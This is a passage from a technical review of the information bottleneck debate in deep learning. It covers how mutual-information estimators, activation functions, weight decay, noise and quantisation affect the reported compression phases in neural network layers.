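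The problem has affected which networks researchers study. For MNIST, Saxe and colleagues used hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units, and kept the last three small because the kernel density estimate is more accurate in fewer dimensions. Wickstrøm and colleagues reused these layer sizes. Their estimator can also be used on wide layers because its kernel width increases with the typical distance between examples.

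Even when the true entropy is finite and can change, estimating it for a wide layer may require more data than anyone has. Nothnagel and Geiger drew 1,000 samples of D independent binary digits, for which the true entropy grows in proportion to D. The plug-in estimate began to fall below the true entropy at about seven or eight digits, then levelled off at log₂ 1,000, just under 10 bits, because each sample was by then a pattern that occurred only once. If a layer of 20 fair binary units lost 5 of its 20 bits during training, an estimate from 1,000 examples would barely change. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that about 800 validation examples, as in the 12-digit task, are enough for a layer of seven binary neurons, and 10,000 for a layer of ten. Most earlier studies of binary networks used wider layers than this.

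Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* that, even with added noise, the number of samples needed to estimate a representation's entropy grows exponentially with its dimension, whichever estimator one uses. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks may need fewer samples.

### Estimates that increase with depth

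Estimates can violate the data processing inequality by rising from one layer to the next. For the eight points scaled by 1/4, the binned estimate is 1 bit. If the next layer multiplies its input by 4, the points return to their original positions, each in its own bin, and the estimate rises to 3 bits. The estimated information about the label can also rise. With the bins shifted by half a width, it is 0.5 bits for the scaled points, and it returns to 1 bit if the next layer spreads the two classes apart.

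As Saxe and colleagues point out, the inequality itself still holds. The second layer in the example computes its output from the first layer's exact activations, not the binned ones. Because the binned first-layer activations are not a step in the chain of layers, the inequality doesn't require them to carry at least as much information about the input as the binned second-layer activations. The inequality would apply if the network passed the rounded or noisy values on to the next layer, as some networks do by design. In the experiment by Saxe and colleagues, bins spaced equally before the tanh function produced estimates that visibly violated the inequality.

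Wickstrøm and colleagues treat agreement with the inequality as a sign of a good estimator. Judging by the average difference between successive layers, their estimator satisfied it at every layer of the small MNIST network and at all but one layer of VGG16. This is weaker support than it seems, because an estimator that returned log₂ N for every layer would pass the same test. In a deterministic network that keeps all its examples distinct, the true values for successive layers are equal, so an estimate that declines steadily with depth is inaccurate even though it satisfies the inequality.

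The same reasoning applies to the vertical axis, Î(T;Y), during training. Geiger argues that a network must fit its labels to classify well, but that the information plane need not show this as a fitting phase. If the bins are small enough to separate all the examples from the start, Î(T;Y) is already at its maximum before training and cannot rise. Whether a fitting phase appears therefore depends on the bin width as much as on what the network has learned.

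### Twenty studies of the information plane

Geiger surveyed 20 studies that tracked these estimates while training a classifier. Six observed compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results, with compression in some networks or settings but not in others. Grouping the studies by estimator gives the following counts:

| Estimator | Studies | Compression | Mixed | No compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
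| Binning, including one version with hashing | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Binning together with another estimator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Kernel density estimate only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matrix-based entropy | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MINE or variational methods | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Other methods | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 20 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

All eight studies that used binning found compression at least some of the time. There are too few studies to credit this to binning alone, because they also differ in their networks, data and training methods. Seven of the nine mixed studies trained both ReLU networks and networks with tanh or a similar bounded function, and the choice of activation function often changes the result.

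Three of the six studies that observed compression relied on MINE or variational methods, and one of the three also used a nearest-neighbour estimator. Geiger leaves unclear how MINE and variational methods relate to geometry. The review therefore gives a reason to doubt that the true information fell in half of the clearest reports of compression, but it does not establish what fell instead.

The impossibility argument does not apply to a few studies in the table, because their networks were binary or noisy and had a finite I(X;T) that could change. These studies also disagree, since one on binarised networks reported compression, while an exact calculation for stochastic binary networks found none.

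### The information plane as a summary of geometry

Geiger does not conclude that researchers should abandon the information plane. The geometric interpretation gives it, in the words of the review, a "renewed justification": it can show how the arrangement of representations changes during training, provided that the reader takes the estimator into account. (Geiger also judged the evidence for a causal link between compression and generalisation to be weaker than the evidence against one.)

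On this interpretation, the horizontal axis shows how many groups of representations are distinguishable at the chosen scale, and the vertical axis shows how well those groups match the classes. A layer that moves left at constant height is merging examples of the same class. If it also moves down, it is merging examples of different classes. A move up and to the right may mean only that small initial activations have spread over more bins. Two numbers per layer and epoch summarize a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions, but they cannot distinguish shrinking from clustering, as the eight points show. Plotting the total variance and the within-class variance would distinguish them directly, without bins.

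The geometric interpretation of binning estimates follows from the formula. In a deterministic network with a fixed data set and fixed bins, the estimate of I(X;T) depends only on where the representations lie, so it cannot change unless they move. The same holds for kernel estimates with a fixed width. Adilova and colleagues, including Bernhard Geiger, treat the point as established for binning. Geiger's survey is less conclusive about how the representations moved in a particular study. He worked mainly from plots that other researchers had published, and a plot compatible with geometric compression is weaker evidence than distances measured in the network itself. Some published descriptions were also incomplete, and the survey's table has question marks for the training method of three studies and the activation function of a fourth.

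The survey was also narrow in scope, leaving out autoencoders, networks trained for regression, and studies that analyzed networks only after training. Sixteen of its 20 studies used MNIST or the 12-digit task from the 2017 experiment, and only a few examined large convolutional networks.

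## Activation functions, weight size and the compression phase

A compression phase appears when training moves representations closer together relative to the scale of the mutual information estimator, such as its bin width. Saxe and colleagues traced this movement to growing weights. Large weights push tanh outputs toward −1 or 1, where many inputs fall into the same bin. ReLU has no upper limit, so the same growth spreads its outputs out.

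### One unit with a growing weight

Saxe and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a single hidden unit that computes tanh(wX) or max(0, wX), where the input X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. For tanh, the probability that the output lands between bin borders b and b′ is the probability that X lies between tanh⁻¹(b)/w and tanh⁻¹(b′)/w. The normal distribution gives this probability exactly, so the binned estimate has no sampling error.

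The table applies the formula to seven weights. It uses 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 for tanh, as in the 2017 experiment, and bins of the same width with no upper limit for ReLU.

| Weight w | Tanh outputs in the two outermost bins | Binned Î(X;T), tanh | Binned Î(X;T), ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 4.6 bits | 2.7 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 bits | 3.3 bits |
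| 2 | 40% | 4.2 bits | 3.9 bits |
| 5 | 74% | 2.8 bits | 4.6 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 bits | 5.1 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 bits | 6.8 bits |

At w = 0.1, nearly all the tanh outputs lie within 0.2 of zero and occupy only a few bins. At w = 1, they fill the 30 bins almost evenly, and the estimate is close to its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. At larger weights, the outputs pile up near −1 and 1, until the binned output gives only the sign of X, which is 1 bit.

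A ReLU unit outputs zero for the negative half of the inputs. As the weight grows, the outputs for the positive half spread over more bins, and once the weight is large, each doubling of it adds about half a bit.

The true I(X;T) is infinite for both units at every weight in the table, so the rise and fall of the estimate for the tanh unit depend on the choice of bins. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly over wX instead of tanh(wX), the estimate kept rising with the weight.

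### Why tanh units saturate during training

A unit is saturated when its activation function returns values close to the function's limits. Training usually starts with small weights, and tanh(x) is almost equal to x when x is near zero. A tanh network with small weights can therefore compute little more than a linear function of its input. For the network to learn a nonlinear task, its weights have to grow until at least some examples reach the curved part of tanh.

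Saxe and colleagues confirmed that the weights grew in both their ReLU and tanh networks. In the tanh network trained on the 12-digit task, the activations of the last three layers eventually collected in the top and bottom bins.

Saturation is another possible explanation for the slow progress that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed during the compression phase. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but only about 0.02 where the output is 0.99. A unit saturated at that level passes back a gradient about 50 times smaller than one with an output near zero, so the weights before it change more slowly.

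### Tests on full networks

Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the 2017 result with the original code and tanh units. They then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers. Î(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, with no compression phase. Both networks performed well on test data.

They repeated the comparison on MNIST with larger networks and a kernel density estimate, but trained each network only once because of the computation required. The tanh network compressed. In the ReLU network, only the final layer did, and that layer used sigmoid units, which are bounded like tanh. This contrast within one network is good evidence that the activation function affects compression, because all the layers shared the same data and training.

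Two other activation functions fit the pattern on the 12-digit task. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), has the same limits as tanh but approaches them more slowly, and it produced less compression. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of ReLU and produced no compression. A nearest-neighbour estimator also showed entropy falling in several tanh layers but in none of the ReLU layers.

A wider layer could compress in ways that a single unit cannot, for example if its units became highly correlated or stopped responding to some input directions. To look for such effects, Saxe and colleagues used linear teacher and student networks, as in their experiment on irrelevant inputs, but made every input relevant. They again calculated the mutual information exactly for an assumed amount of noise, and found no compression.

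The paper acknowledges that this result is limited because all the input directions had the same variance and the teacher's weights were random, so no direction was special. However, the total did not fall in the experiment with irrelevant inputs either.

### Compression without gradient noise

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed compression to random fluctuations in stochastic gradient descent. Saxe and colleagues tested this by training the same kinds of networks both with weight updates after each randomly chosen example and with the gradient computed over the whole training set at every step, which leaves no randomness in the updates.

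The tanh networks compressed clearly under both methods, while the ReLU networks did not compress under either. Gradient noise is therefore not necessary for the compression phase.

The experiments also suggest that gradient noise alone is not enough to cause compression. In every network examined, the gradient went from mostly signal to mostly noise during training, which is the transition from drift to diffusion in the information-bottleneck account. This transition also occurred in the ReLU and linear networks, which did not compress.

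The full-batch result also makes it more likely that something other than noise, such as how quickly the weights grow, explains the link Shwartz-Ziv found between batch size and the start of compression. The tests do not rule out a contribution from noise in other networks, but noise is not needed to explain the 2017 findings.

### The reply about estimation

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded on OpenReview, where researchers publicly discuss conference submissions. They titled their response "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that went through both phases. Saxe and colleagues then added the kernel density and nearest-neighbour estimates and still found no compression with ReLU. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*.

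The ReLU counterexample counts against any claim that ReLU networks never compress in the information plane. The criticism that mutual information was poorly estimated is weaker. In a deterministic network the true I(X;T) almost never changes, so a more accurate estimator would show a flatter curve for tanh as well as for ReLU. Saxe and colleagues also point out that their calculation for linear networks involved no estimation error. In effect, the two sides disagreed about which bins or noise to assume.

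Lorenzen and colleagues repeated both experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins. The tanh network still showed two phases in the layers that could be told apart, although the estimates rose with the number of bins. The ReLU network again showed no compression with 100 bins, but with 30 bins its estimates were unusable because the information about the label no longer fell steadily from layer to layer. They also tested networks that actually round their activations to 8 bits, which makes estimation unnecessary, and again found no compression phase in the hidden ReLU layers on this task.

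### A faster estimator finds compression with ReLU

Noshad, Zeng and Hero (2018) addressed the dispute in *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs*, using a new estimator called EDGE. They reported compression in the ReLU network that Saxe and colleagues had studied.

EDGE shifts each coordinate by a random amount, divides it by a chosen width and rounds down, which places each point in a grid cell. A random function then assigns the cells to a limited number of buckets, which keeps the computing time proportional to the number of examples. EDGE does this for both inputs and representations, counts how often each input bucket occurs with each representation bucket, and combines the results for several widths so that their main errors cancel.

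Noshad and colleagues proved that the estimate converges quickly to the true value, but their proof assumes, among other things, that no pair of values is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be if the two variables were independent. In a deterministic network with continuous inputs, X fixes T completely, so this ratio has no upper limit and the guarantee does not apply. Representations in the same cell also always share a bucket, so EDGE responds to distance much as binning does. The finding shows that the representations of some ReLU networks can move closer together at the scales EDGE uses, but not that their true mutual information fell.

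### Bins that adapt to each layer

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, objected to how Saxe and colleagues binned activations in ReLU networks, setting the range of the bins by the largest activation over all of training. The largest activations can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. If the maximum is 100 and there are 100 bins, a layer whose activations stay below 1 falls entirely into the lowest bin and appears to carry no information. As that layer's activations grow, its estimated information rises, which could mask compression.

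Chelombiev and colleagues therefore drew new bins for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. They also adapted the kernel density estimate by scaling the noise variance with the largest activation in the layer.

These adaptive bins remove the effect seen in the one-unit model. Tanh preserves the order of its inputs, so in that model each bin would hold the same inputs at every weight, and the estimate would not change until rounding made some outputs equal. In a layer with several units, the estimate can still fall if the units become more alike. For example, two units with 30 equally filled bins each give 9.8 bits if they vary independently, but only 4.9 bits if they always land in the same bin as each other. The estimate can also fall if more activations become exactly equal, for example when more ReLU outputs are zero.

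Chelombiev and colleagues trained 50 networks for each activation function on the 12-digit task, with hidden layers of the same sizes as in the 2017 experiment. The ReLU networks differed only in their random initial weights but behaved very differently. Some compressed, sometimes before any fitting, others only fitted, and in others the hidden layers barely moved. These changes mostly cancelled out when averaged over the 50 runs, so a plot of the average hides compression in individual networks. A single run can also suggest a general pattern where there is none.

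Tanh compressed most strongly, but ELU, Swish and a shifted version of softplus, which have no upper limit, also compressed on average. All three are nearly flat for very negative inputs, so they can map many of these inputs to similar values. Ordinary softplus has the same shape as the shifted version but scored differently, so shape alone does not determine the score.

These experiments refute the strong claim that compression requires an activation function bounded on both sides. They do not contradict the narrower explanation of the 2017 plots, because those plots used fixed bins and tanh. Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive their estimators rigorously and that their networks were very small.

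They also compared compression with accuracy. Each layer's compression score was the fraction by which Î(X;T) ended below its highest value, so a layer that peaked at 8 bits and finished at 6 scored 0.25. Compression in the hidden layers did not correlate significantly with accuracy, either across ReLU runs or across activation functions. In the ReLU runs, only compression in the output layer correlated significantly with accuracy.

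### How weight decay shrinks and silences units

Chelombiev and colleagues found that ReLU networks compressed consistently when they added weight decay (L2 regularisation), which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Averaged over the initialisations, the networks compressed strongly late in training. A larger penalty moved the layers closer to a single point in the information plane and affected layers near the input most. Test accuracy kept rising at this stage, whereas networks without the penalty usually began to over-fit.

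With ordinary gradient descent, weight decay changes each update to

w ← (1 − ημ) · w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss without the penalty, η is the step size and μ is the strength of the penalty. The first term shrinks every weight by the same small fraction at each step. Only weights that keep reducing the loss receive a gradient that restores them. If ημ is 0.001 and a weight receives no such gradient, it falls to 37% of its size after 1,000 steps and to below 1% after 5,000. (Chelombiev and colleagues used Adam, a method that rescales each weight's gradient, so the shrinkage in their networks was less uniform.)

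Adaptive bins compensate for uniform shrinking, so an estimate that uses them falls only if something else happens, such as units becoming redundant or silent.

A ReLU unit always outputs 0 if the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias is negative for every example. For instance, a unit that receives two binary digits and computes max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) outputs 0, 1, 1 and 3 for the four possible inputs. If weight decay reduces both weights to 0.4 but leaves the bias at −1, the sum is never above −0.2, and the output is always 0. The unit then passes back no gradient, so training on these examples can no longer restore its weights.

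Silencing a unit can lower the true I(X;T). If this unit were the only one in its layer, the information about the input would drop from 1.5 bits to 0. In a wider layer, the remaining active units may still separate all the inputs, in which case no information is lost. The layers in these experiments have only three to five units and little redundancy, so some real loss is plausible. However, Chelombiev and colleagues did not count silent units or calculate the true values.

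An entire ReLU layer can also end up outputting zero for every input, even without weight decay. Lorenzen and colleagues occasionally saw this during training, and the layer never recovered. Such a layer is maximally compressed but carries no information about the label, so the network can do no better than guess. They therefore discarded and repeated any run with an accuracy below 55%.

Compression in the information plane can therefore occur both when the weights grow until the units saturate, as in the tanh networks, and when a penalty keeps the weights small, as in the regularised ReLU networks.

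### A complexity term based on synergy

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) replaces I(X;T) with a new quantity based on synergy, the information that several variables provide only in combination. In XOR, for example, neither digit alone carries information about the label, but together they determine it.

For N input features, Westphal and colleagues define synergy as

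Syn = I(X;Y) − (1/N) · Σ [ I(X⁻ⁱ;Y) + I(Xⁱ;Y) ],

where Xⁱ is the i-th feature and X⁻ⁱ is all the others. The sum runs over the features. For XOR, I(X;Y) is 1 bit and every term in the sum is zero, so the synergy is 1 bit. If the label simply equals the first digit, the average is 1 bit and the synergy is zero.

The new complexity term is half the average in this formula, with a variable Q in place of the label:

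C = (1/2N) · Σ [ I(X⁻ⁱ;Q) + I(Xⁱ;Q) ].

Q combines the network's output Z with the label Y. It gives more weight to pairs that occur more often than they would by chance, which emphasises correct predictions. If the network makes no errors, Q is the label.

Suppose, in an example with Z in place of Q, that a network first outputs the digit x₁ and later learns to output the XOR of x₁ and x₂. C falls from 0.5 bits to 0, which looks like compression, but the output carries exactly 1 bit about the input both before and after. After the change, no single digit predicts the output.

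Westphal and colleagues repeated the activation-function experiment with tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus and Swish. In their binned estimates, the standard Î(X;T) of the final layer showed compression only with tanh, whereas C fell with all five. They rescaled both axes to run from 0 to 1, so the plots do not show the size of the falls in bits.

They also reported compression in ResNets, a family of deep convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so they first reduced each image to 50 numbers. They then estimated C from 5,000 images with 30 bins per variable. Forty-nine features with 30 bins each allow vastly more than 5,000 combinations, so nearly every image probably has its own combination. In that case, the estimate of I(X⁻ⁱ;Q) is close to the entropy of the binned Q, whichever feature is left out. Much of the measured fall could then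 reflect outputs gathering into fewer bins, as in the older plots.

Other estimators gave less consistent results. A kernel density estimate showed the same pattern for the five activation functions but no interpretable phases in the ResNets. A third method, which transforms the variables to normal distributions before estimating mutual information, often showed compression in both the old and the new quantity across the activation functions, though C frequently rose again afterwards, and it gave no interpretable result for the ResNets. Westphal and colleagues regard the overall agreement as strong support for their theory, but the evidence for the ResNets comes only from binning.

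The new theory replaces the original claim about compression. The 2017 claim concerned what each hidden layer retains about the input, but T does not appear in C. Two networks with the same outputs throughout training would have the same C, even if only one had tightly clustered hidden representations. For a network that makes no errors, C depends only on the data and the labelling rule.

Westphal and colleagues prove a formal link between the two theories. For a network without errors, the new objective is never smaller than the old one, because C cannot exceed I(X;T). But C can fall while I(X;T) stays the same. On the 12-digit task, C is at most 1 bit for a network without errors, while I(X;T) in a deterministic tanh network is 12 bits throughout training.

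The theory also relies on the older one for part of its argument that synergy improves generalisation. Westphal and colleagues argue that, at equal total information, a more synergistic function of the data and independent noise carries less information about each of them separately. They then treat carrying less information about the input as an advantage, citing the information-bottleneck literature, including the 2017 experiment. Their second argument, that a function less sensitive to noise should generalise better, does not rely on that premise.

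## Networks in which mutual information is finite

If a network itself computes with noisy or coarsely rounded activations, the choice of bins or noise is no longer arbitrary, because later layers receive only the noisy or rounded values. I(X;T) is then a property of the network, and it is finite and changes with the weights.

In a deterministic network, two inputs remain distinguishable however little their activations differ. Adding random noise with standard deviation σ to the activations hides differences much smaller than σ. A unit with outputs between −1 and 1 and normally distributed noise can carry at most ½·log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits about the input, which is 3.3 bits for σ = 0.1 and 7.6 bits for σ = 0.005. Rounding has a similar effect, since a unit with 256 possible values carries at most 8 bits. The weights determine how far apart the activations for different inputs lie, and therefore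 how close the information comes to the limit.

### Noise inside the network and noise added for measurement

Kernel density estimates also add normally distributed noise, but only in the calculation. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, dividing the first weight, w₁, by 10 and multiplying the second, w₂, by 10 lowered such an estimate without changing any output. If the hidden unit itself adds noise with variance 0.1, the output is w₂·(w₁x + noise). If both weights start at 1, the same rescaling raises the noise variance at the output from 0.1 to 10, while the variance due to the input stays at 1. The drop in information is then a real loss, because the output is mostly noise.

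Noise inside the network also affects training, because the weights have to work despite it. The data processing inequality holds for the measured quantities.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, σ, to every hidden neuron, and none to the output. They wanted the noise to be part of the network's operation, to act equally on every neuron as binning does, and to leave the network similar to those used in practice. To check the similarity, they trained four-layer convolutional networks on the MNIST digits. Averaged over eight random initialisations, the number of errors on the validation images was 50 for the deterministic network, 50 at σ = 0.05, 51 at σ = 0.1, 86 at σ = 0.2 and 2,200 at σ = 0.5. At the lower noise levels, the representations also pointed in similar directions to those of the deterministic network.

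### Representations as signals on a noisy channel

In a noisy channel such as a radio link, the sender transmits one of several signals, noise shifts it, and the receiver has to work out which signal was sent. Goldfeld and colleagues treat a hidden layer as such a channel. The activations before noise are the signals, and I(X;T) measures how well a receiver could tell them apart. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable groups of activations.

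Their smallest example is one tanh neuron with σ = 0.01 and four equally likely inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. Training increases the weight w from zero and keeps the bias near −2.3w, which places the steep part of tanh between the classes. The table gives the activations before noise at four values of w.

| Weight w | Activations for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Distinguishable groups | I(X;T) |
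|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | −0.990, −0.929, −0.572, 0.336 | 4 | 2.0 bits |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 3 | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.999, 0.970 | 2 | 0.8 bits |

The information first rises as the activations spread out. It then falls in two steps, first when the activations for inputs −3 and −1 merge, and again when those for input 1 join them. The remaining 0.8 bits are the entropy of the label.

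With much larger noise, the three inputs of the first class can never be told apart, so I(X;T) only rises as the two classes separate. The same movement of the activations can therefore produce a compression phase at one noise level and none at another, even though I(X;T) is well defined at both.

Goldfeld and colleagues also produced compression without saturation, using a network of two leaky ReLU neurons in series. Leaky ReLU has no upper or lower limit, so it does not saturate. As the first neuron learned, four inputs of one class moved onto the part of the function where the slope is only one tenth, which brought their activations together and lowered I(X;T). The researchers chose the initial weights to make this effect visible, so the example shows that such compression is possible but not that it is common.

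### An estimator with a guarantee

In a network with several noisy layers, no exact formula for I(X;T) is available. Goldfeld and colleagues start from

I(X;T) = h(T) − average over inputs x of h(T | X = x),

where h is differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. To estimate the first term, they run the data through the network and record the layer's activations just before it adds its own noise. Placing a bell curve of width σ on each recorded point and averaging the curves gives an approximate distribution of T. For the second term, they run each input through the network many times, with fresh noise in the earlier layers, and average the bell curves in the same way. They then calculate the entropies of these averaged distributions by random sampling.

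Unlike the kernel density estimate, which uses the same kind of bell curves, this method uses noise that the network actually contains. For a layer of d units with outputs between −1 and 1, the expected error is at most

(8·cᵈ + d·log(1 + 1/σ²)) / (4√n),

where c is a constant and n is both the number of inputs and the number of runs per input. Four times as many samples halve the bound, but the samples required grow exponentially with the width of the layer.

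Even for a small network, the bound requires an impractical 4 billion samples to keep the error within about a tenth of the main plot's vertical scale. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the results. The evidence that the published curves are accurate therefore comes from that check rather than from the theorem.

### Information falls as classes cluster

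The estimator was applied to the 12-digit task and layer sizes of the 2017 experiment, with tanh units and σ = 0.005. The network classified 97% of the test patterns correctly. In the fifth hidden layer, which has three neurons, I(X;T) first rose as the representations spread out along a curve. Around epoch 80, the representations began to cluster and I(X;T) fell. It fell further as saturating units pushed the representations into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations.

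This is a compression phase in the true I(X;T), subject to estimation error. Histograms of the distances between representations confirmed the geometric explanation. From the third layer on, representations of the same class became much closer to each other than to those of the other class.

To test whether clustering through saturation caused the fall, Goldfeld and colleagues prevented the weights from growing. After every gradient step, they applied a second update to each layer's weight matrix W:

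W ← W − α · (W·Wᵀ − I) · W,

where I is the identity matrix and α is a small number. This pushes the rows of W towards length 1 and towards being perpendicular to each other. For a single weight of 3, the update subtracts 24α, while a weight of 0.5 grows slightly. With this orthonormal regularisation, most units did not saturate, no tight clusters formed, and compression disappeared apart from small fluctuations early in training. Test accuracy was 98%. Because the intervention removed saturation, clustering and compression together, it is stronger evidence than a correlation between their curves.

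Other versions of the network gave these results:

- **Linear units:** I(X;T) fell without any saturation as clusters formed and the layers projected the data into fewer dimensions. The network reached only 89% test accuracy. Saxe and colleagues had found no compression in their linear networks, but those had a different task and no noise during training.
- **ReLU units:** There was almost no compression. Many activations gathered at zero, which lowers the information, but the positive ones spread out, which raises it.
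- **Tanh units with σ = 0.01:** The representations still clustered, but compression was very mild. The larger noise had already blurred most differences within a class, so tightening the classes removed little further information.

### Binned entropy as a measure of clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues also calculated the binned entropy of the noisy networks, using bins ten times as wide as σ. The binned entropy differed in value from I(X;T), but the two rose and fell together. This supports using binned entropy to measure clustering, including in deterministic networks.

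The measure fails in wide layers. In a deterministic MNIST network trained with dropout, two bins per neuron were enough to give nearly every one of 10,000 images its own combination, in every layer and at every epoch. The researchers therefore looked at neurons one at a time. In the third layer, which has 128 neurons, the binned entropy of most individual neurons declined during training. At the bin size with the weakest trend, the average decline was 0.002 nats per epoch, or roughly a third of a bit over the 128 epochs. (One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

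Distances between pairs of images showed clustering in the two fully connected layers, where distances within classes separated from distances between classes after one epoch. In the two convolutional layers, these distances overlapped almost as much as they did for the original pixels.

### Exact information in networks that round

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided both added noise and estimation by training quantised networks. After each layer, the network divides the range between the smallest and largest activations of the current epoch into equally spaced levels, then rounds every activation to one of these levels before passing it to the next layer.

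On the 12-digit task, the researchers ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and counted how often each combination of rounded activations occurred. These counts give the exact I(X;T) because the patterns are the complete set of inputs. The researchers used 8-bit activations, which have 256 levels, and averaged 50 networks for each activation function. The quantised networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

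In the output layer, I(X;T) rose and then fell whether the hidden layers used tanh or ReLU. This layer converts its inputs into class probabilities, and Geiger points out that fewer combinations of output values are possible as confidence grows.

Whether the hidden layers compressed depended on the activation function. With tanh, the last hidden layer compressed after a fitting phase that was interrupted by a smaller fall in I(X;T). The earlier tanh layers kept nearly all the information throughout training. With ReLU, no hidden layer had a compression phase, and I(X;T) in the last one rose slightly after about 1,800 epochs. The ReLU layers carried less than the full 12 bits, so they lost some information, but training did not increase the amount lost.

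### Was the 2017 result an artefact of binning?

Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the original findings were not artefacts of binning. This is correct in that a tanh network can have a compression phase when its information is calculated exactly. But their other results show that the phase depends on how coarsely the network rounds.

Networks with 32-bit activations lost hardly any information between layers, as expected for nearly continuous networks. With 4-bit activations, which have 16 levels, more of the tanh layers moved visibly in the information plane, and the plots resembled those from 2017. However, these networks classified less accurately. The 2017 experiment used 30 bins, which is closer to 4-bit rounding than to 8-bit rounding, which has 256 levels.

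But the 2017 network passed on unrounded activations, so it lost no information when its representations gathered into fewer bins. A network that rounds its activations to a similar grid does lose information when this happens. The exact calculation also supports Saxe and colleagues' claim about ReLU, at least for this task.

In a further test, Lorenzen and colleagues first trained the quantised networks on randomly shuffled labels for 1,000 epochs. Information about the input increased in every layer where a change was visible. Information about the true labels also increased in the hidden layers, most clearly with ReLU, although the networks had not yet seen those labels. A layer that distinguishes more inputs automatically carries more information about any property of the inputs. A rise in I(T;Y) in a hidden layer during the fitting phase is therefore not enough to show that the network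 has learned the task.

The researchers also trained a ReLU network on MNIST with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units. Its layers had small compression phases at around 1,500 epochs, so the lack of compression on the 12-digit task does not apply to all ReLU networks. Having only two units to represent ten digits limited the accuracy to about 90%. Networks with four layers of ten units, or with convolutional layers, reached about 95% or more, but I(X;T) in their hidden layers stayed almost constant at its maximum, even with 8-bit rounding.

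Nothnagel and Geiger object that some of these measurements used too little data. A layer of eight 8-bit units can take about 10¹⁹ states, and reliable estimation would require around 10³⁵ examples in the worst case. The objection applies to MNIST if the aim is to learn about digit images in general, but not to the 12-digit results, where the data contain every possible input.

### Binary networks with and without randomness

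Exact calculation is also possible when each unit outputs only 0 or 1. Nguyen and Choi (2019), in *Markov Information Bottleneck to Improve Information Flow in Stochastic Neural Networks*, studied networks whose units make this choice at random. A unit outputs 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is its weighted input plus its bias. Their network had hidden layers of 10, 8, 6 and 4 units. The widest layer has 1,024 possible states, so a computer can calculate the probability of every state for each of the 4,096 input patterns.

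The researchers trained five networks on the 12-digit task for up to 20,000 epochs. Both I(X;T) and I(T;Y) increased from small initial values, more slowly in deeper layers, with no compression phase. They also trained networks with an explicit penalty on information about the input, which slowed the increase in the deeper layers. Geiger also sees no compression phase in these curves. However, Nguyen and Choi report a late decline in label information and argue that input information should then decline too.

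A single unit suggests why the information rises. Suppose z is +0.1 for half the inputs and −0.1 for the rest. The unit then outputs 1 with probability 0.525 or 0.475, so its output carries only about 0.002 bits. If the weight grows until z is ±1, the output carries 0.16 bits, and at ±5 it carries 0.94 bits. Growing weights raise the information in a random unit because they make its output more predictable. They can lower the information in a tanh unit with fixed noise because they saturate it.

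In deterministic binary networks, a unit's output depends only on the sign of z. Raj, Nayak and Kalyani (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Binary Neural Networks via Information Bottleneck*, trained such networks on MNIST and the 12-digit task. According to Geiger, all layers appeared to fit the labels and compress the input at the same time, rather than in two phases. But each MNIST layer had 20 units, which allows about a million output patterns, and there were only 60,000 images. Nothnagel and Geiger argue that the mutual information estimates were saturated, at least early in training.

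They therefore trained 375 binary networks on four data sets and, with two exceptions on the 12-digit task, measured only layers narrow enough for reliable estimates of mutual information. The data sets were the 12-digit patterns, MNIST, the CIFAR-10 photographs and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They defined the compression factor as the fraction by which the average estimate over the last 50 epochs falls below the highest estimate. It was at least 25% in a large majority of the experiments.

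Compression followed a different course in each network. In one MNIST network, I(X;T) fell within the first hundred epochs and ended just above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The layer had mostly reduced the images to ten patterns, apparently one for each digit. In a Fashion-MNIST network, I(X;T) in the last hidden layer fell and then rose almost to the level of the layer before it, which suggests that the last layer was only relabelling the previous layer's patterns. In a CIFAR-10 network, I(X;T) fell early, before the information about the label had risen much.

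Distances cannot create a false impression of compression in these networks, because two binary patterns are either identical or differ in at least one unit. But in the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger present, I(X;T) was highest at the first epoch, so a high compression factor there means only that training reduced the variety of random initial patterns. It does not show that the layer first acquired information about the input and later discarded it, as the 2017 account requires.

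### Why the type of dropout matters

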